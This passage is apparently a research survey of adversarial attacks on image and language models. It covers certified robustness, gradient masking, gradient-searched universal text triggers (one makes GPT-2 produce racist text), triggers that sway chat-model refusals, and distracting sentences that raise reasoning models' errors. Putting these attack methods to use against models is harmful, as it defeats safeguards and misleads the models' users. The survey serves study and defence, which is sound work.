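The formula follows from a worst-case argument. Shifting the image by a distance r shifts all its noisy copies by r. A's share of the copies falls fastest if a flat boundary separates the region labelled A from everything else and the image moves straight towards it. A's position on the bell curve then drops by r/σ. In the corresponding worst case for B, B's position rises by r/σ. At r = 0.3 in the example, A still has at least 75% of the copies and B at most 25%. At r = 0.64, both could have 50%, so the guarantee ends. No formula based only on p_A, p_B and σ can guarantee a larger radius, because the guarantee would be false for a classifier with flat boundaries.

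p_A must be estimated from a finite number of copies. If 900 of 1,000 copies get label A, a cautious lower bound with a 0.1% risk of error is about 0.87. Taking all the remaining probability as the upper bound for B reduces the certified radius from 0.64 to about 0.56. Because the bound could be wrong, the certificate is a probabilistic guarantee, as *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes it. More copies bring the bound closer to the true value but require more computation. More noise increases the radius for given probabilities but makes the picture harder to recognise, which lowers p_A.

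Cohen and colleagues built an ImageNet classifier with a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, meaning that for 49% of test images, the classifier's label was correct and no perturbation shorter than 0.5 could change it. At the time, no other certification method worked on ImageNet.

A radius of this kind covers only small changes. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 produces a perturbation of length 1.74, well outside the example's radius of 0.64, which allows only about 3/255 per value if the change is spread evenly. Turning one black pixel white produces a perturbation of length 1.73, so the certificate doesn't cover even a one-pixel patch of that kind. The universal perturbations against ImageNet networks had a length of 2,000 on the 0-to-255 scale, or about 7.8 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is about sixteen times the radius of 0.5.

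Rotating or shifting a picture slightly can also produce a large Euclidean change that people barely notice. Smoothing with other kinds of noise can certify regions of other shapes, but *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) also points to a series of negative results about the method.

A certificate shows that a label is stable, but the label can still be wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* measures an attack on a smoothed classifier by the radius within which the wrong label is certified. If a picture has already been altered when the classifier's owner receives it, the owner could therefore obtain a valid certificate for a wrong label.

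### Defences that hid their gradients

Certified accuracy is a lower limit on a classifier's accuracy under the stated perturbations, apart from a small risk of error in the estimates. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit, because a better attack may exist. In another demonstration by Croce and colleagues, on 50 images, one network scored 58% under a simple attack and 52% after two attacks that were more accurate.

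The difference can be far larger if a defence disrupts the gradients the attack relies on, an effect called gradient masking. The attack uses the slope of the network's loss to decide how to change the image. If the loss is flat or erratic around the image, the slope gives no useful direction, and the attack can miss a harmful perturbation that lies close by. The tester then mistakes the failed attack for evidence of robustness.

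Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. The defences' inventors claimed that all nine could withstand attackers with white-box access, but offered no proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues developed new attacks that defeated six of these seven completely and one partially, using perturbations within the limits the inventors had set.

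The gradients failed for three reasons. Some defences processed the image with an operation that has no usable slope, such as rounding its colour values. Others made random changes to the image or the network, so a gradient computed for one random draw was misleading for the next. A third group repeated a computation on the image many times, which made the gradients shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large.

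None of these obstacles removed the harmful perturbations. An attacker could approximate the missing slope, average over many random draws (as Brown and colleagues did to make a patch work from different positions) or restate the problem to avoid the long series. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of the seven defences, to 5% and 9% for two others and to 55% for the last. These figures can't be used to rank the defences because they come from tests on different datasets.

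One of the two remaining defences was adversarial training with a multi-step search, developed by Madry and colleagues. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and more than two years later it still had 44.04% under AutoAttack. Losing only about three points as attacks improved is better evidence of robustness than any single test at the time of publication.

Athalye and colleagues list signs that something is wrong with a test:

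- A single large step fools the network more often than many small ones, which suggests that the longer search is getting stuck.
- An attack without access to gradients does better than one that has it, although the second attacker could always ignore the extra information.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images, although it could replace the whole picture.
- Random sampling finds harmful perturbations where the gradient search finds none.
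- Raising the limit on the perturbation does not raise the attack's success.

Researchers began to assume that a defence was free of masking if it showed none of the signs on this list. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs miss some cases, particularly among defences that add random noise to the network. The list is therefore useful for finding flawed tests, but passing it doesn't show that a test was sound.

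### Adapting the test to the defence

The 2018 results made adaptive attacks a normal part of publishing a defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The paper also re-examined thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had already undergone adaptive tests. All thirteen were substantially weaker than claimed, and most were no real improvement on an undefended network.

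The new attacks used well-known tools and were simpler than the tests in the original papers. A common mistake in those papers was to reuse an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without rethinking it for the new one. One of the thirteen defences kept only the largest values in each layer and set the rest to zero, which made the outputs change abruptly and deliberately destroyed the gradients. It has a robust accuracy of 18.50% in RobustBench's older ranking.

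Tramèr and colleagues draw several rules from these cases. A test should start with the simplest attack and add complexity only if that attack fails, because the causes of failure are then easier to find. It should cover the whole defence, including any step that cleans up the image first, and concentrate on the component the defence mainly relies on. The tester needs a loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to success. With a badly chosen loss, even a perfect search would return images that do not fool the classifier. If gradients are unreliable, the tester should try methods that do not use them.

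They also advise using a strong attack when a new defence is combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues often found such combinations worse than adversarial training alone, although many papers had claimed that they were better than either part. If the new component keeps the attack used in training from finding strong perturbations, the network is trained on weak ones and never learns to handle strong ones.

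RobustBench instead gives every network the same test so that it can rank them. Croce and colleagues admit only networks that generally have usable gradients, involve no randomness and run no search of their own when classifying an image. These conditions exclude the three kinds of defence that had misled testers in 2018. They explain that defences that break the conditions often only make gradient-based attacks harder, unless they come with provable guarantees, as smoothing does. One of AutoAttack's four parts needs no gradients, and *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) cites this as a reason to trust its results. In the older ranking, the standard test gave four defences from 2019 and 2020 robust accuracies between 0.00% and 1.35%, although their clean accuracies were around 90%.

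Croce and colleagues argue that, within these conditions, a standard test is accurate enough in most cases, and they replace its result when someone submits a more successful adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues maintain that adaptive testing cannot be automated, because none of their attacks would have worked on all thirteen defences. The two positions are compatible as long as nobody applies the standard test to a defence it was not designed for. Language models may reduce the work of adaptive testing. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures how well they can re-test published image defences on their own. Models from that period reduced some defences' accuracy to almost zero but had no effect on others. Re-tests of defences for language models in 2025 found, as in image classification, that protections that had looked strong in their original evaluations failed once the tests took account of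 how they worked.

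## Nonsense words that flip the answers of text models

In 2019, Wallace and colleagues applied the idea of a universal image perturbation to text. Most of the triggers their search found look like nonsense. For example, putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of a favourable film review usually makes a classifier label the review negative. The classifiers were small by current standards, but later researchers have reused the search on larger models. Defenders can use a similar search to look for planted triggers.

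### Searching over words

The search looks for the trigger a that minimises the average loss E[L(ỹ, f(a; t))] from the first section. If the goal is to make the model label positive reviews as negative, the inputs t are positive reviews and the target label ỹ is "negative". Whoever runs the search chooses the trigger's length in advance.

The search starts from a neutral filler such as "the the the". It puts the filler in front of a batch of reviews, runs the model and computes ∇L, the gradient of the average loss with respect to the embedding e of each filler word. It then gives every word in the vocabulary, with embedding e′, the score

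(e′ − e) · ∇L.

The dot stands for multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the new word replaced the old one, so the word with the lowest score is the most promising.

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, with the current word at (0, 0) and a gradient of (1, −2). A candidate at (1, 0) scores 1 × 1 + 0 × (−2) = 1, so it would raise the loss. A candidate at (0, 1) scores −2, and one at (−1, 1) scores −1 − 2 = −3. The search would choose the candidate at (−1, 1) because its score is the lowest.

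For the models in the study, scoring the whole vocabulary took less computation than running the model once. The scores are rough, because the gradient describes how the loss changes when e changes slightly, and another word's embedding may be far from e. The program therefore tries the 20 to 100 best-scoring words for each position on the batch and measures the real loss. In the example, the word at (0, 1) would still be chosen if its measured loss turned out lower. The program works through the positions from left to right and can keep several of the best triggers at each step, which is called beam search. Keeping five helped considerably on reading comprehension but hardly at all on classification. The process repeats with new batches until the trigger stops improving.

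### Film reviews and sentence pairs

For the reviews, Wallace and colleagues barred the search from using words that express a sentiment, such as "amazing", since these would change what the review means. The trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" cut the classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and "comedy comedy blutarsky" cut its accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers worked better. Accuracy on positive reviews fell to 46% with one word and 13% with ten. Another classifier used ELMo, a method that builds each word's embedding from its letters and its context. A made-up four-character word cut that classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%.

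The second task used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model has to decide whether the second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Wallace and colleagues put a single trigger word in front of the hypothesis. They built the triggers using two models, ESIM and Decomposable Attention, and used a third, Decomposable Attention with ELMo, only for testing. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the five most effective words for each correct label.

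| Correct label | ESIM | Decomposable Attention | Version with ELMo, not used in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 88.7 | 89.0 | 90.3 |
| Neutral | 80.9 | 63.7 | 64.1 |
| Contradiction | 8.0 | 18.2 | 19.4 |

The 99.43% figure for "nobody" comes from the Decomposable Attention model. Other words led the model to a different wrong answer on the same entailment pairs. With "championship", it labelled 98.40% of them neutral.

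### Answers taken from the trigger

SQuAD is a dataset of questions about short passages, which the model answers by marking a stretch of the passage. Here the trigger contains the answer the attacker wants, such as "new york" for "where" questions, and the search changes only the words around it. One resulting trigger, shortened, reads "where new york where where where". An attack counted as successful only if the model marked exactly the planted answer.

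Wallace and colleagues built the triggers using a model called BiDAF and tested them on three others: a BiDAF with ELMo, a BiDAF that reads each word as a series of characters, and QANet, which has a different architecture. The last column shows BiDAF's results with the planted answer but not the words around it.

| Question | BiDAF | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with characters | BiDAF, answer alone |
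|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6% | 14.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% | 0.6% |
| Who | 48.3% | 21.9% | 4.2% | 15.4% | 13.8% |
| When | 44.0% | 20.8% | 31.4% | 18.0% | 28.6% |
| Where | 46.7% | 9.4% | 5.9% | 9.4% | 16.9% |

The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure, 72% of "why" questions, for which the planted answer was a violent phrase. Wallace and colleagues obtained this figure by removing words from the "why" trigger one at a time and using the ELMo model's answers to find the best shortened version, which made that model give the planted answer to 72.9% of the 155 "why" questions. On BiDAF itself, every removal made the trigger less effective. An attacker would need to query the target model to find the shortened version, so the 72.9% does not measure transfer alone. The 49.7% in the table is the fairer measure of how well the "why" trigger transfers to a model the attacker has no access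 to.

The words around the answer in a trigger often still work when the answer is changed. When Wallace and colleagues replaced "new york" with "los angeles" and left the rest of the trigger alone, it succeeded on 49.2% of "where" questions. They also cut every question down to its question word, such as "who?" or "when?". The triggers then succeeded every time for "who", "when" and "where", and 96% of the time for "why". BiDAF evidently relies heavily on finding an answer of the right type in a place where such answers usually appear, and the rest of the question only partly protects it from the triggers.

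### Regularities in the training data

On the sentence pairs, Wallace and colleagues traced the triggers to dataset artefacts, which are accidental regularities in how people built the dataset. They measured how strongly each word in the hypotheses goes with each label by

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ],

where PMI stands for pointwise mutual information and p for the share of the data in which the word, the label or both occur. If a third of all pairs are contradictions, and 90% of the hypotheses with a certain word are too, the fraction is 2.7 and the PMI is about 1. A word unrelated to the label has a PMI of 0.

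"Nobody" has the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the contradiction label of any word in SNLI. "Sleeping", "cats" and "aliens" are also near the top, and the search found all of them. A model can reduce its training loss by answering "contradiction" whenever it sees such a word, without comparing the two sentences. Such a word is what Ilyas and colleagues, writing about images, called a useful but non-robust feature. However, a few triggers, such as "adoptive" and "conspicuous", had low PMI with their target labels.

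Tests that skip the search give better evidence. Wallace and colleagues took the words with the highest pointwise mutual information with the contradiction label in the data and put them in front of hypotheses that did follow from their premises. Accuracy fell to 2.26% with "no" and 1.45% with "tv". Many words apparently carry such associations. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) drew words at random and kept the most damaging one, "sisters", which cut accuracy on entailment pairs from 91.0% to 0.6%. So the gradient is hardly necessary on this dataset.

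The artefacts explain less on other tasks. In reading comprehension, "because" is the word most typical of the text just before the answer to a "why" question. But when Wallace and colleagues built triggers only from such typical words, the best one for "why" never succeeded, and the others did little better than the planted answer alone. Word order also matters, and a count of words can't capture it. Shuffling the words of the "why" trigger reduced its average success on BiDAF from 31.6% to 1.7%.

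*Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (Xu, Broda and colleagues, 2022) tested the explanation on a model that flags unfair clauses in online terms of service. An eight-token trigger found by search cut the model's accuracy on unfair clauses from 80.1% to 16.9%. Eight words chosen by plain PMI cut it only to around 76%, and eight chosen by a related statistic that gives frequent words more weight cut it to around 60%. Word statistics thus account for perhaps a third of the searched trigger's effect. This still matters to a company that keeps its model secret but publishes its training data.

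### Why contradictions held up better

Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models treat a large overlap in wording between the two sentences as a sign of entailment. A fixed word can't increase this overlap, because it would have to match a different first sentence each time. A trigger therefore can't easily turn a contradiction into an entailment.

This covers only one of the two possible errors, because a trigger could also make the model label contradictions neutral, and overlap doesn't obviously prevent that. "Championship" made the model label nearly all the entailment pairs neutral, but the best words against contradictions did this to only 29% to 36% of those pairs. Perhaps the hypotheses in these pairs already contain words like "nobody" or "sleeping", and a single extra word can't outweigh their effect on the model's answer.

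Contradictions had resisted the earlier triggers largely because those triggers were short. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) ran Wallace and colleagues' search with eight words, and ESIM's accuracy on contradictions fell from 79.83% to 23.02%.

### Larger models and a geometric explanation

The classifiers in the 2019 experiments learned their tasks from fairly small datasets. In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) repeated the review experiment on DistilBERT, a compact model pre-trained on a large body of general text. The pre-training evidently gave little protection. Five tokens cut the model's accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%, and ten cut it to 0.4%. On negative reviews, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 10% with five tokens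 and 1.6% with ten.

Subhash and colleagues also tested whether text triggers work by being conspicuous, as Brown and colleagues had suggested image patches do. If so, DistilBERT's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on every other, should favour the trigger. The team found no conclusive evidence of this.

Subhash and colleagues proposed a geometric explanation and tested it on text generation, leaving sentiment classification for later. Wallace and colleagues had found a nonsensical string of six tokens that made GPT-2, an early text generator, produce explicitly racist statements in 63 of 100 samples. The string ended in the name of a racial group, but that name alone had this effect in only 2% of samples. Subhash and colleagues suggested that the whole string falls in the same region of the model's internal space as racist text, so the model would continue it as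 it would a meaningful racist sentence.

To check this, they gave GPT-2 ten sets of sentences, including variants of the trigger, the racist text used to build it, other racist text, neutral sentences and positive sentences about racial groups. The model's last layer computes 768 numbers for each token. They averaged these across each sentence's tokens to represent the sentence as one point, then used UMAP to reduce the points to fewer dimensions. The triggers lay closest to the two sets of racist text and farther from the positive sentences about racial groups, so the mention of a racial group alone doesn't explain the result. The result held when they varied the settings and kept up to 250 dimensions.

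The results were less clear for triggers on two other topics. A trigger built from claims that the Earth is flat also lay close to sentences saying that it is not, and a trigger built from anti-vaccination text lay close to sentences in favour of vaccines. When GPT-2 continued these triggers, it sometimes argued for the opposite side too. The position of a trigger may therefore reflect its topic better than its opinion.

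Subhash and colleagues warn that reducing the number of dimensions can give an incomplete picture. Relying on the last layer is also a difficulty, because GPT-2 uses that layer to predict the next token. Any string that makes racist continuations likely should therefore resemble racist text there, whatever the mechanism. Measurements from earlier layers, which Subhash and colleagues name as future work, would be more informative.

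### The dispute over transfer

A trigger is called "universal" because it works on many inputs, whether or not it works on other models. Wallace and colleagues reported that their triggers transferred imperfectly to other models on every task they tried. To improve transfer, they built reading-comprehension triggers using two copies of BiDAF that differed only in their random starting weights. For "who", "when" and "where" questions, this raised the success rate in seven of nine tests on other models and lowered it in two.

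Song and colleagues also found that triggers transferred between film-review classifiers. Triggers built on a small recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, lowered the accuracy of the pre-trained model BERT by 14 points on positive reviews and 51 on negative ones. Triggers transferred between two collections of film reviews lowered accuracy by 18 to 34 points. In all these tests, the two models had learned from the same or similar datasets, which should make transfer easiest if triggers exploit regularities in the data.

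Carraz Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023), in *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, used nearly the same gradient search to find five-token strings that help a language model complete facts, such as a person's place of birth, and tested whether those strings worked on other models. Strings found with the standard version of BERT produced the right answer 50.09% of the time on that model and 47.01% on the larger BERT, but only 4.70% on GPT-2. The GPT-2 figure exaggerates the loss, because GPT-2 reached only 11.36% with strings found for GPT-2 itself. Across the fifteen models tested, strings still generally lost accuracy on other models, and lost more on models of a different type.

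Searching with two models instead of one sometimes improved accuracy. When BERT proposed candidate words and a model called T5 chose among them, average accuracy over the fifteen models was 29.48%, compared with 26.87% for BERT alone and 18.88% for T5 alone. When T5 proposed and a medium-sized GPT-2 chose, the average was 15.98%, lower than with either alone. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues could not predict which pairs would work. The strings from the most successful pair contained more real English words than those from single models, so the nonsense may arise partly because the search fits one model too closely.

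Similar searches have found triggers that affect whether chat models refuse requests. However, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, found that these triggers transferred inconsistently among 13 open models, even within one family.

These studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Wallace and colleagues tested a few models trained on one dataset, whereas the later studies tested models with different training data and training methods. One successful transfer shows that a trigger can work on another model, but showing that triggers generally transfer requires testing many models and running the search many times.

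### Fluent triggers and changed meanings

A reader or a simple filter can spot most of these triggers. Song and colleagues note that the words in "zoning tapping fiennes" each occur 14 times on average in the training reviews, compared with 6,700 times for words in ordinary reviews. To find triggers that read more like English, they used a text generator that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase, and used the gradient to adjust these numbers instead of replacing the words directly. They kept the numbers within a set distance of their starting values, because the generator produces worse text outside that range. They ran the search from 256 starting points and chose the phrase that best combined fluency and effect.

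One of the fluent phrases, "the accident forced the empty windows shut down", reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 89.00% to 26.95%, a smaller drop than the one to 15.51% caused by an eight-word trigger from the original search. When raters compared one trigger of each kind, they found the fluent one more natural in 78% of judgements. When they judged texts singly, they accepted 44% of those with fluent triggers as natural, compared with 23% of those with the original kind and 83% of real texts.

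A phrase that makes sense can also change what the text says. For neutral sentence pairs, Song and colleagues' search found the phrase "the man drowned in hospital and died in". A hypothesis that begins this way may well contradict the first sentence. If it does, the model's new answer is correct, and the test wrongly counts it as an error. The same problem may arise even with the single word "nobody", since a reader could take it as denying the sentence that follows. Ordinary irrelevant sentences avoid the problem because they don't change the right answer.

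*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) tested triggers on models that check claims against evidence. The triggers lowered the models' F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms, by 0.264, but they also often reversed the claim's meaning. Some of the models' apparent errors were therefore correct responses to a changed claim. When the search also had to keep the claim's meaning similar, the triggers became much weaker at making models treat supported claims as refuted.

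The same objection applies to the fluent triggers of 2026. Arockiaraj and colleagues restricted the search to common patterns of word types, such as adverb, adjective and noun, and penalised phrases that GPT-2 found improbable. Their three-word triggers cut accuracy on positive reviews to as low as 4%. Unlike Wallace and colleagues, they allowed words that express a sentiment. One trigger was "irredeemably disgusting garbage", and a classifier that labels a text negative when it opens with that phrase is reacting to the phrase's plain meaning. Sampling words at random and keeping the most effective did nearly as well as the original gradient search. The random method's "pointless sooooo lifeless" cut accuracy from 91.0% to 11.3%, compared with 8.6% for the search. These results therefore provide little evidence about triggers whose effect exceeds their meaning.

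### Defences

Arockiaraj and colleagues also tried adversarial training. In each of 100 rounds, they searched for new triggers, put them in front of training reviews with the correct labels, and trained the model further. Accuracy on negative reviews under attack rose from 3.04% to 48.83%, and accuracy on clean reviews rose from 82.47% to 83.88%.

A second defence plants triggers in the model on purpose. In *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, Le, Park and Lee (2020) trained a classifier to react to certain bait words. An attacker's search tends to find these words because they offer the easiest way to change the label, and a second classifier checks inputs for them. In most of their tests, this detected up to 99% of attacks, with false alarms on under 2% of clean inputs. The defence depends on the attacker using the bait words, and *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (2024) reports triggers designed to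 evade the detector.

In *CR-UTP*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2024) adapted randomised smoothing to text. Their method hides random words in many copies of the input, rather than adding noise as is done with images, and takes a vote over the model's answers. Universal triggers are harder to neutralise this way than changes tailored to one text, because they work in almost any context and the defence has to hide the trigger itself. A tailored change often depends on the exact wording around it, so hiding almost any word may break it.

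Suppose that a single visible trigger word is enough to fool the model. If the defence hides each word with probability p, it hides all r words of a trigger in a fraction p^r of the copies. The defence wins the vote only if this fraction exceeds one half. This requires p to be above 50% for a one-word trigger, 71% for two words and 79% for three, and at 79% only about a fifth of the review is left to classify.

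Lou and colleagues searched for instructions to the model that still work when most words of the input text are hidden, and combined the model's answers under five of these instructions by voting. They tested the method on film reviews with 70% of the words hidden.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Success of the universal trigger | Success of changes tailored to each text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 96.9% | 93.0% |
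| Random hiding of words | 80.8% | 79.9% | 45.2% |
| Lou and colleagues' method | 85.5% | 50.6% | 21.3% |

The tailored changes in the last column alter individual characters, and the clean accuracies come from the runs with the universal trigger. With the best defence in the table, the universal trigger still succeeded about half the time, and accuracy on clean reviews fell by seven points. Adversarial training did worse in another comparison by the same researchers, lowering the success rate of a different universal attack only from 91.9% to 80.7%, even though the model had trained against that attack.

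## Irrelevant sentences that make reasoning models fail at mathematics

The nonsense words in the previous section misled small classifiers, and a reader could easily spot most of them. Harmless English sentences may also work as triggers on much larger models. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering, make more mistakes on mathematics problems followed by a sentence such as "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives."

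Jia and Liang had already tried to distract models in 2017 by adding sentences to SQuAD passages. The sentences resembled the question but did not change its answer. GSM-IC (2023) added irrelevant sentences to school mathematics problems, and GSM-NoOp (2024), built by Mirzadeh and colleagues, added statements that sound relevant but do not affect the answer. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) lists Mirzadeh's team among several that exposed fragile mathematical reasoning with irrelevant numbers and similar changes. Most of these distractors were fitted to a particular passage or problem, whereas Rajeev and colleagues wanted sentences that could follow any problem.

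They settled on three sentences: the cat fact, advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings for future investments, and a leading question, "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" Suppose a shop takes £30 a day for five days and pays £40 in rent. Its profit is 5 × 30 − 40 = £110. Adding any of the three sentences leaves the correct answer at £110, because the cat fact adds no quantity, the advice doesn't say that the shop saved anything, and the leading question asserts nothing.

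### The search

Reasoning models are slow and expensive to query, so Rajeev and colleagues searched for misleading text using a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, and then tested what they found on a stronger related model, DeepSeek R1. They needed only black-box access. For each problem, GPT-4o proposed text to put before or after it, checked whether the problem still had the same meaning, and revised the text if necessary. DeepSeek V3 then answered the altered problem, and another model compared its answer with the reference answer. If V3 still answered correctly, GPT-4o tried again, up to 20 times.

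V3 got 382 of 2,000 problems wrong without any added text, which left 1,618 for the search. The search found added text that made V3 fail on 574 of them, or 35%. With up to 20 tries per problem, V3 would have failed on nearly as many if it made a mistake on 2% of tries, whatever the added text.

When Rajeev and colleagues gave the 574 altered problems to R1, it got 114 wrong, a transfer rate of about 20%. They then read these problems and solved them by hand. Despite GPT-4o's checks, only 60% still meant the same as the original, and R1's answer really was wrong in about 80% of those. If these percentages apply to all 114, about 55 genuine errors remain, or roughly a tenth of the 574. From these cases they picked the three sentences that did not depend on the content of the problem.

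### The rise in errors

For the main test, Rajeev and colleagues added each sentence to 225 problems drawn from nine sources. They ran the original and altered problems six times each on R1 and on a smaller, distilled model, meaning one trained on R1's outputs. The table gives each model's error rate with the added sentences as a multiple of its ordinary error rate.

| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | Distilled model |
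|---|---|---|
| Savings advice | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| Cat fact | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| Leading question | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

The cat fact thus had no measurable effect on R1 and only a small one on the distilled model, although the paper's abstract says it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The Decoder repeated the mistake in *"Cat attack" on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is*, reporting that simple phrases like the cat fact tripled error rates. That figure comes from the last row, which counts an attack as successful if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer.

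That row counts a problem as failed if any of three runs, each with a different trigger, produces an error. R1's ordinary error rate was 1.5%, and its combined rate was 4.5%. If errors on different runs were independent, three runs with no trigger would produce at least one error on 1 − 0.985³ ≈ 4.4% of problems. For the distilled model, the same calculation gives about 8.3%, compared with a measured 8.0%. But a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems, so three ordinary runs would probably produce errors on fewer problems than this, and part of the combined rise may be real. The rows for single sentences are better evidence because they don't combine several runs.

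These results still rest on few errors. An error rate of 1.5% is about 20 wrong answers in 1,350 runs, and the leading question raised this to about 40. Since each problem was run six times, a few problems could account for much of the difference. The paper also compares the sources of the problems. Its percentages add up to the distilled model's combined 8.0%, so a source listed at 0.5% contributed about one failed problem, too few to show that its problems are more resistant.

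### The wrong answers

The paper prints one example for each sentence, taken from the search on V3. In the savings example, a shop owner spends $25,000, has monthly expenses of $1,500 and recovers the money in ten months. The correct monthly revenue is $4,000, but with the savings advice added, V3 answered $4,625. She would need that revenue if she set aside 20% of each month's profit and used the rest to recover her costs, so V3 apparently treated the advice as a condition of the problem. The mistake is understandable, since the advice contains a number and the problem is about earnings.

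The example with the cat fact is a probability problem whose answer is 56/1,024, or 7/128. V3 answered 7/32, which is 56/256. The error has no visible connection to the cat fact, and V3 might have made it anyway.

In the example with the leading question, Jim and Bob together weigh 200 pounds, and Bob's weight minus three times Jim's equals a quarter of Bob's. Bob therefore weighs four times as much as Jim, or 160 pounds. The paper lists V3's answer as 171.43 before the question was added and 160 afterwards, so the answer it treats as an error is correct. Either adding the question happened to help the model, or the reference answer was wrong.

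R1 was more clearly misled on a geometry problem. It gave the correct length, 61, without the leading question. When the question was added, it made an algebraic mistake, found that none of its candidate answers worked, and chose 175 because the problem "suggests the answer could be around 175". The question contains no fact about the triangle, but a reader could take it as a hint from whoever set the problem, so unlike the cat fact, it can lead the model towards a particular answer.

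### Longer answers

The added sentences also made some answers much longer. In the geometry example, the answer grew from 2,346 tokens to 16,420. Across all the tests, answers more than doubled in length in 32.5% of cases for the distilled model, 16.2% for R1, 9.9% for OpenAI's o1 and 6.0% for its smaller o3-mini. Longer answers cost more and take more time, even when they are correct.

Answers to the same problem also vary in length from one run to the next. Rajeev and colleagues compared error rates with those of repeated runs but did not do the same for length, so it is unclear how often an answer would have doubled in length without the irrelevant sentence.

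### Repeated runs and neutral text

Rajeev and colleagues did not test neutral sentences of the same length, so the errors can't be attributed to what the added sentences say. They also state that people ignore these sentences when asked to solve the problem, but report no test of this.

Later experiments supply parts of the missing comparison. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a search for altered problems that cause failures, and a control in which the model answered each original problem as many times as the search had queried it. Repetition alone raised the failure rate, but the search raised it further in every setting. The altered problems also kept causing failures when the two small models in the experiment answered them five more times. But the alterations were made for individual problems, so the result doesn't directly apply to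 a fixed sentence.

*QMFOL* (2026) tested how length affects performance on logic tasks. Adding twenty irrelevant rules lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy more than any other tested model's, but adding 600 tokens of meaningless filler barely affected it. The content of the rules evidently mattered more than the extra text.

Numbers seem to be especially distracting. In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025), irrelevant sentences lowered scores much more when they contained numbers. One mathematics model's score on GSM8K, a set of school problems, fell from 94.09% to 67.32% as more text containing numbers was added. Sentences without numbers lowered the scores of more than half of the models by between 2% and 10%. This fits the results for R1, where only the savings advice and the leading question, both of which contain a number, raised the error rate.

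### Later versions and newer models

Rajeev and colleagues revised their paper in July 2025. They added the sentences to 1,000 GSM8K problems, and some models became up to 700% more likely to answer wrongly, according to *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?* (Weights & Biases). *Outfox AI with a cat* (Safety News) lists DeepSeek V3, Qwen 3 and Phi-4 among the models tested. A relative rise this large can be small in absolute terms. For example, after a 700% rise, a model that normally fails on 0.5% of problems would fail on 4%. The larger set of problems should make the estimates more stable. The published code, Collinear AI's *CatAttack*, runs each sentence six times on all 1,000 problems by default.

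Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added much more than a sentence to the prompt. They used whole irrelevant documents or conversations, or text generated to resemble the problem without helping to solve it. The table shows accuracy on AIME25, the 2025 edition of a demanding American school competition.

| Model | No added text | Random document | Random conversation | Text resembling the problem |
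|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7% | 81.3% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0% | 86.7% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.0% | 69.8% | 69.3% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 82.7% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 59.3% |

AIME25 has only 30 problems, so a drop of six or seven points is about two problems. The small Qwen model's drop is much larger, although its accuracy without added text is close to Gemini's. The paper's abstract reports losses of up to 80% in state-of-the-art models, but that figure is an 8-billion-weight model's average over eleven tests of several kinds. On AIME25, the same model's accuracy fell from 41.0% to 26.7%.

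Lee and colleagues also found that, when distractors were present, accuracy fell as models wrote longer chains of reasoning, and that models attended disproportionately to the distracting text, especially when they answered wrongly. This may help explain the long answers to Rajeev and colleagues' problems. However, hard problems lead to both long answers and errors, so the length may not cause the errors.

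Models differ widely in their resistance to distraction, and neither size nor training in reasoning predicts it well. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), two small reasoning models solved every four-step logic problem with 128 irrelevant rules added, while the accuracy of a 14-billion-weight version of DeepSeek R1 fell to 65% with 64 such rules. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested a stronger kind of distraction, a second task hidden in the prompt. The accuracy of some open models dropped to nearly zero on one set of questions, but the leading commercial models lost little.

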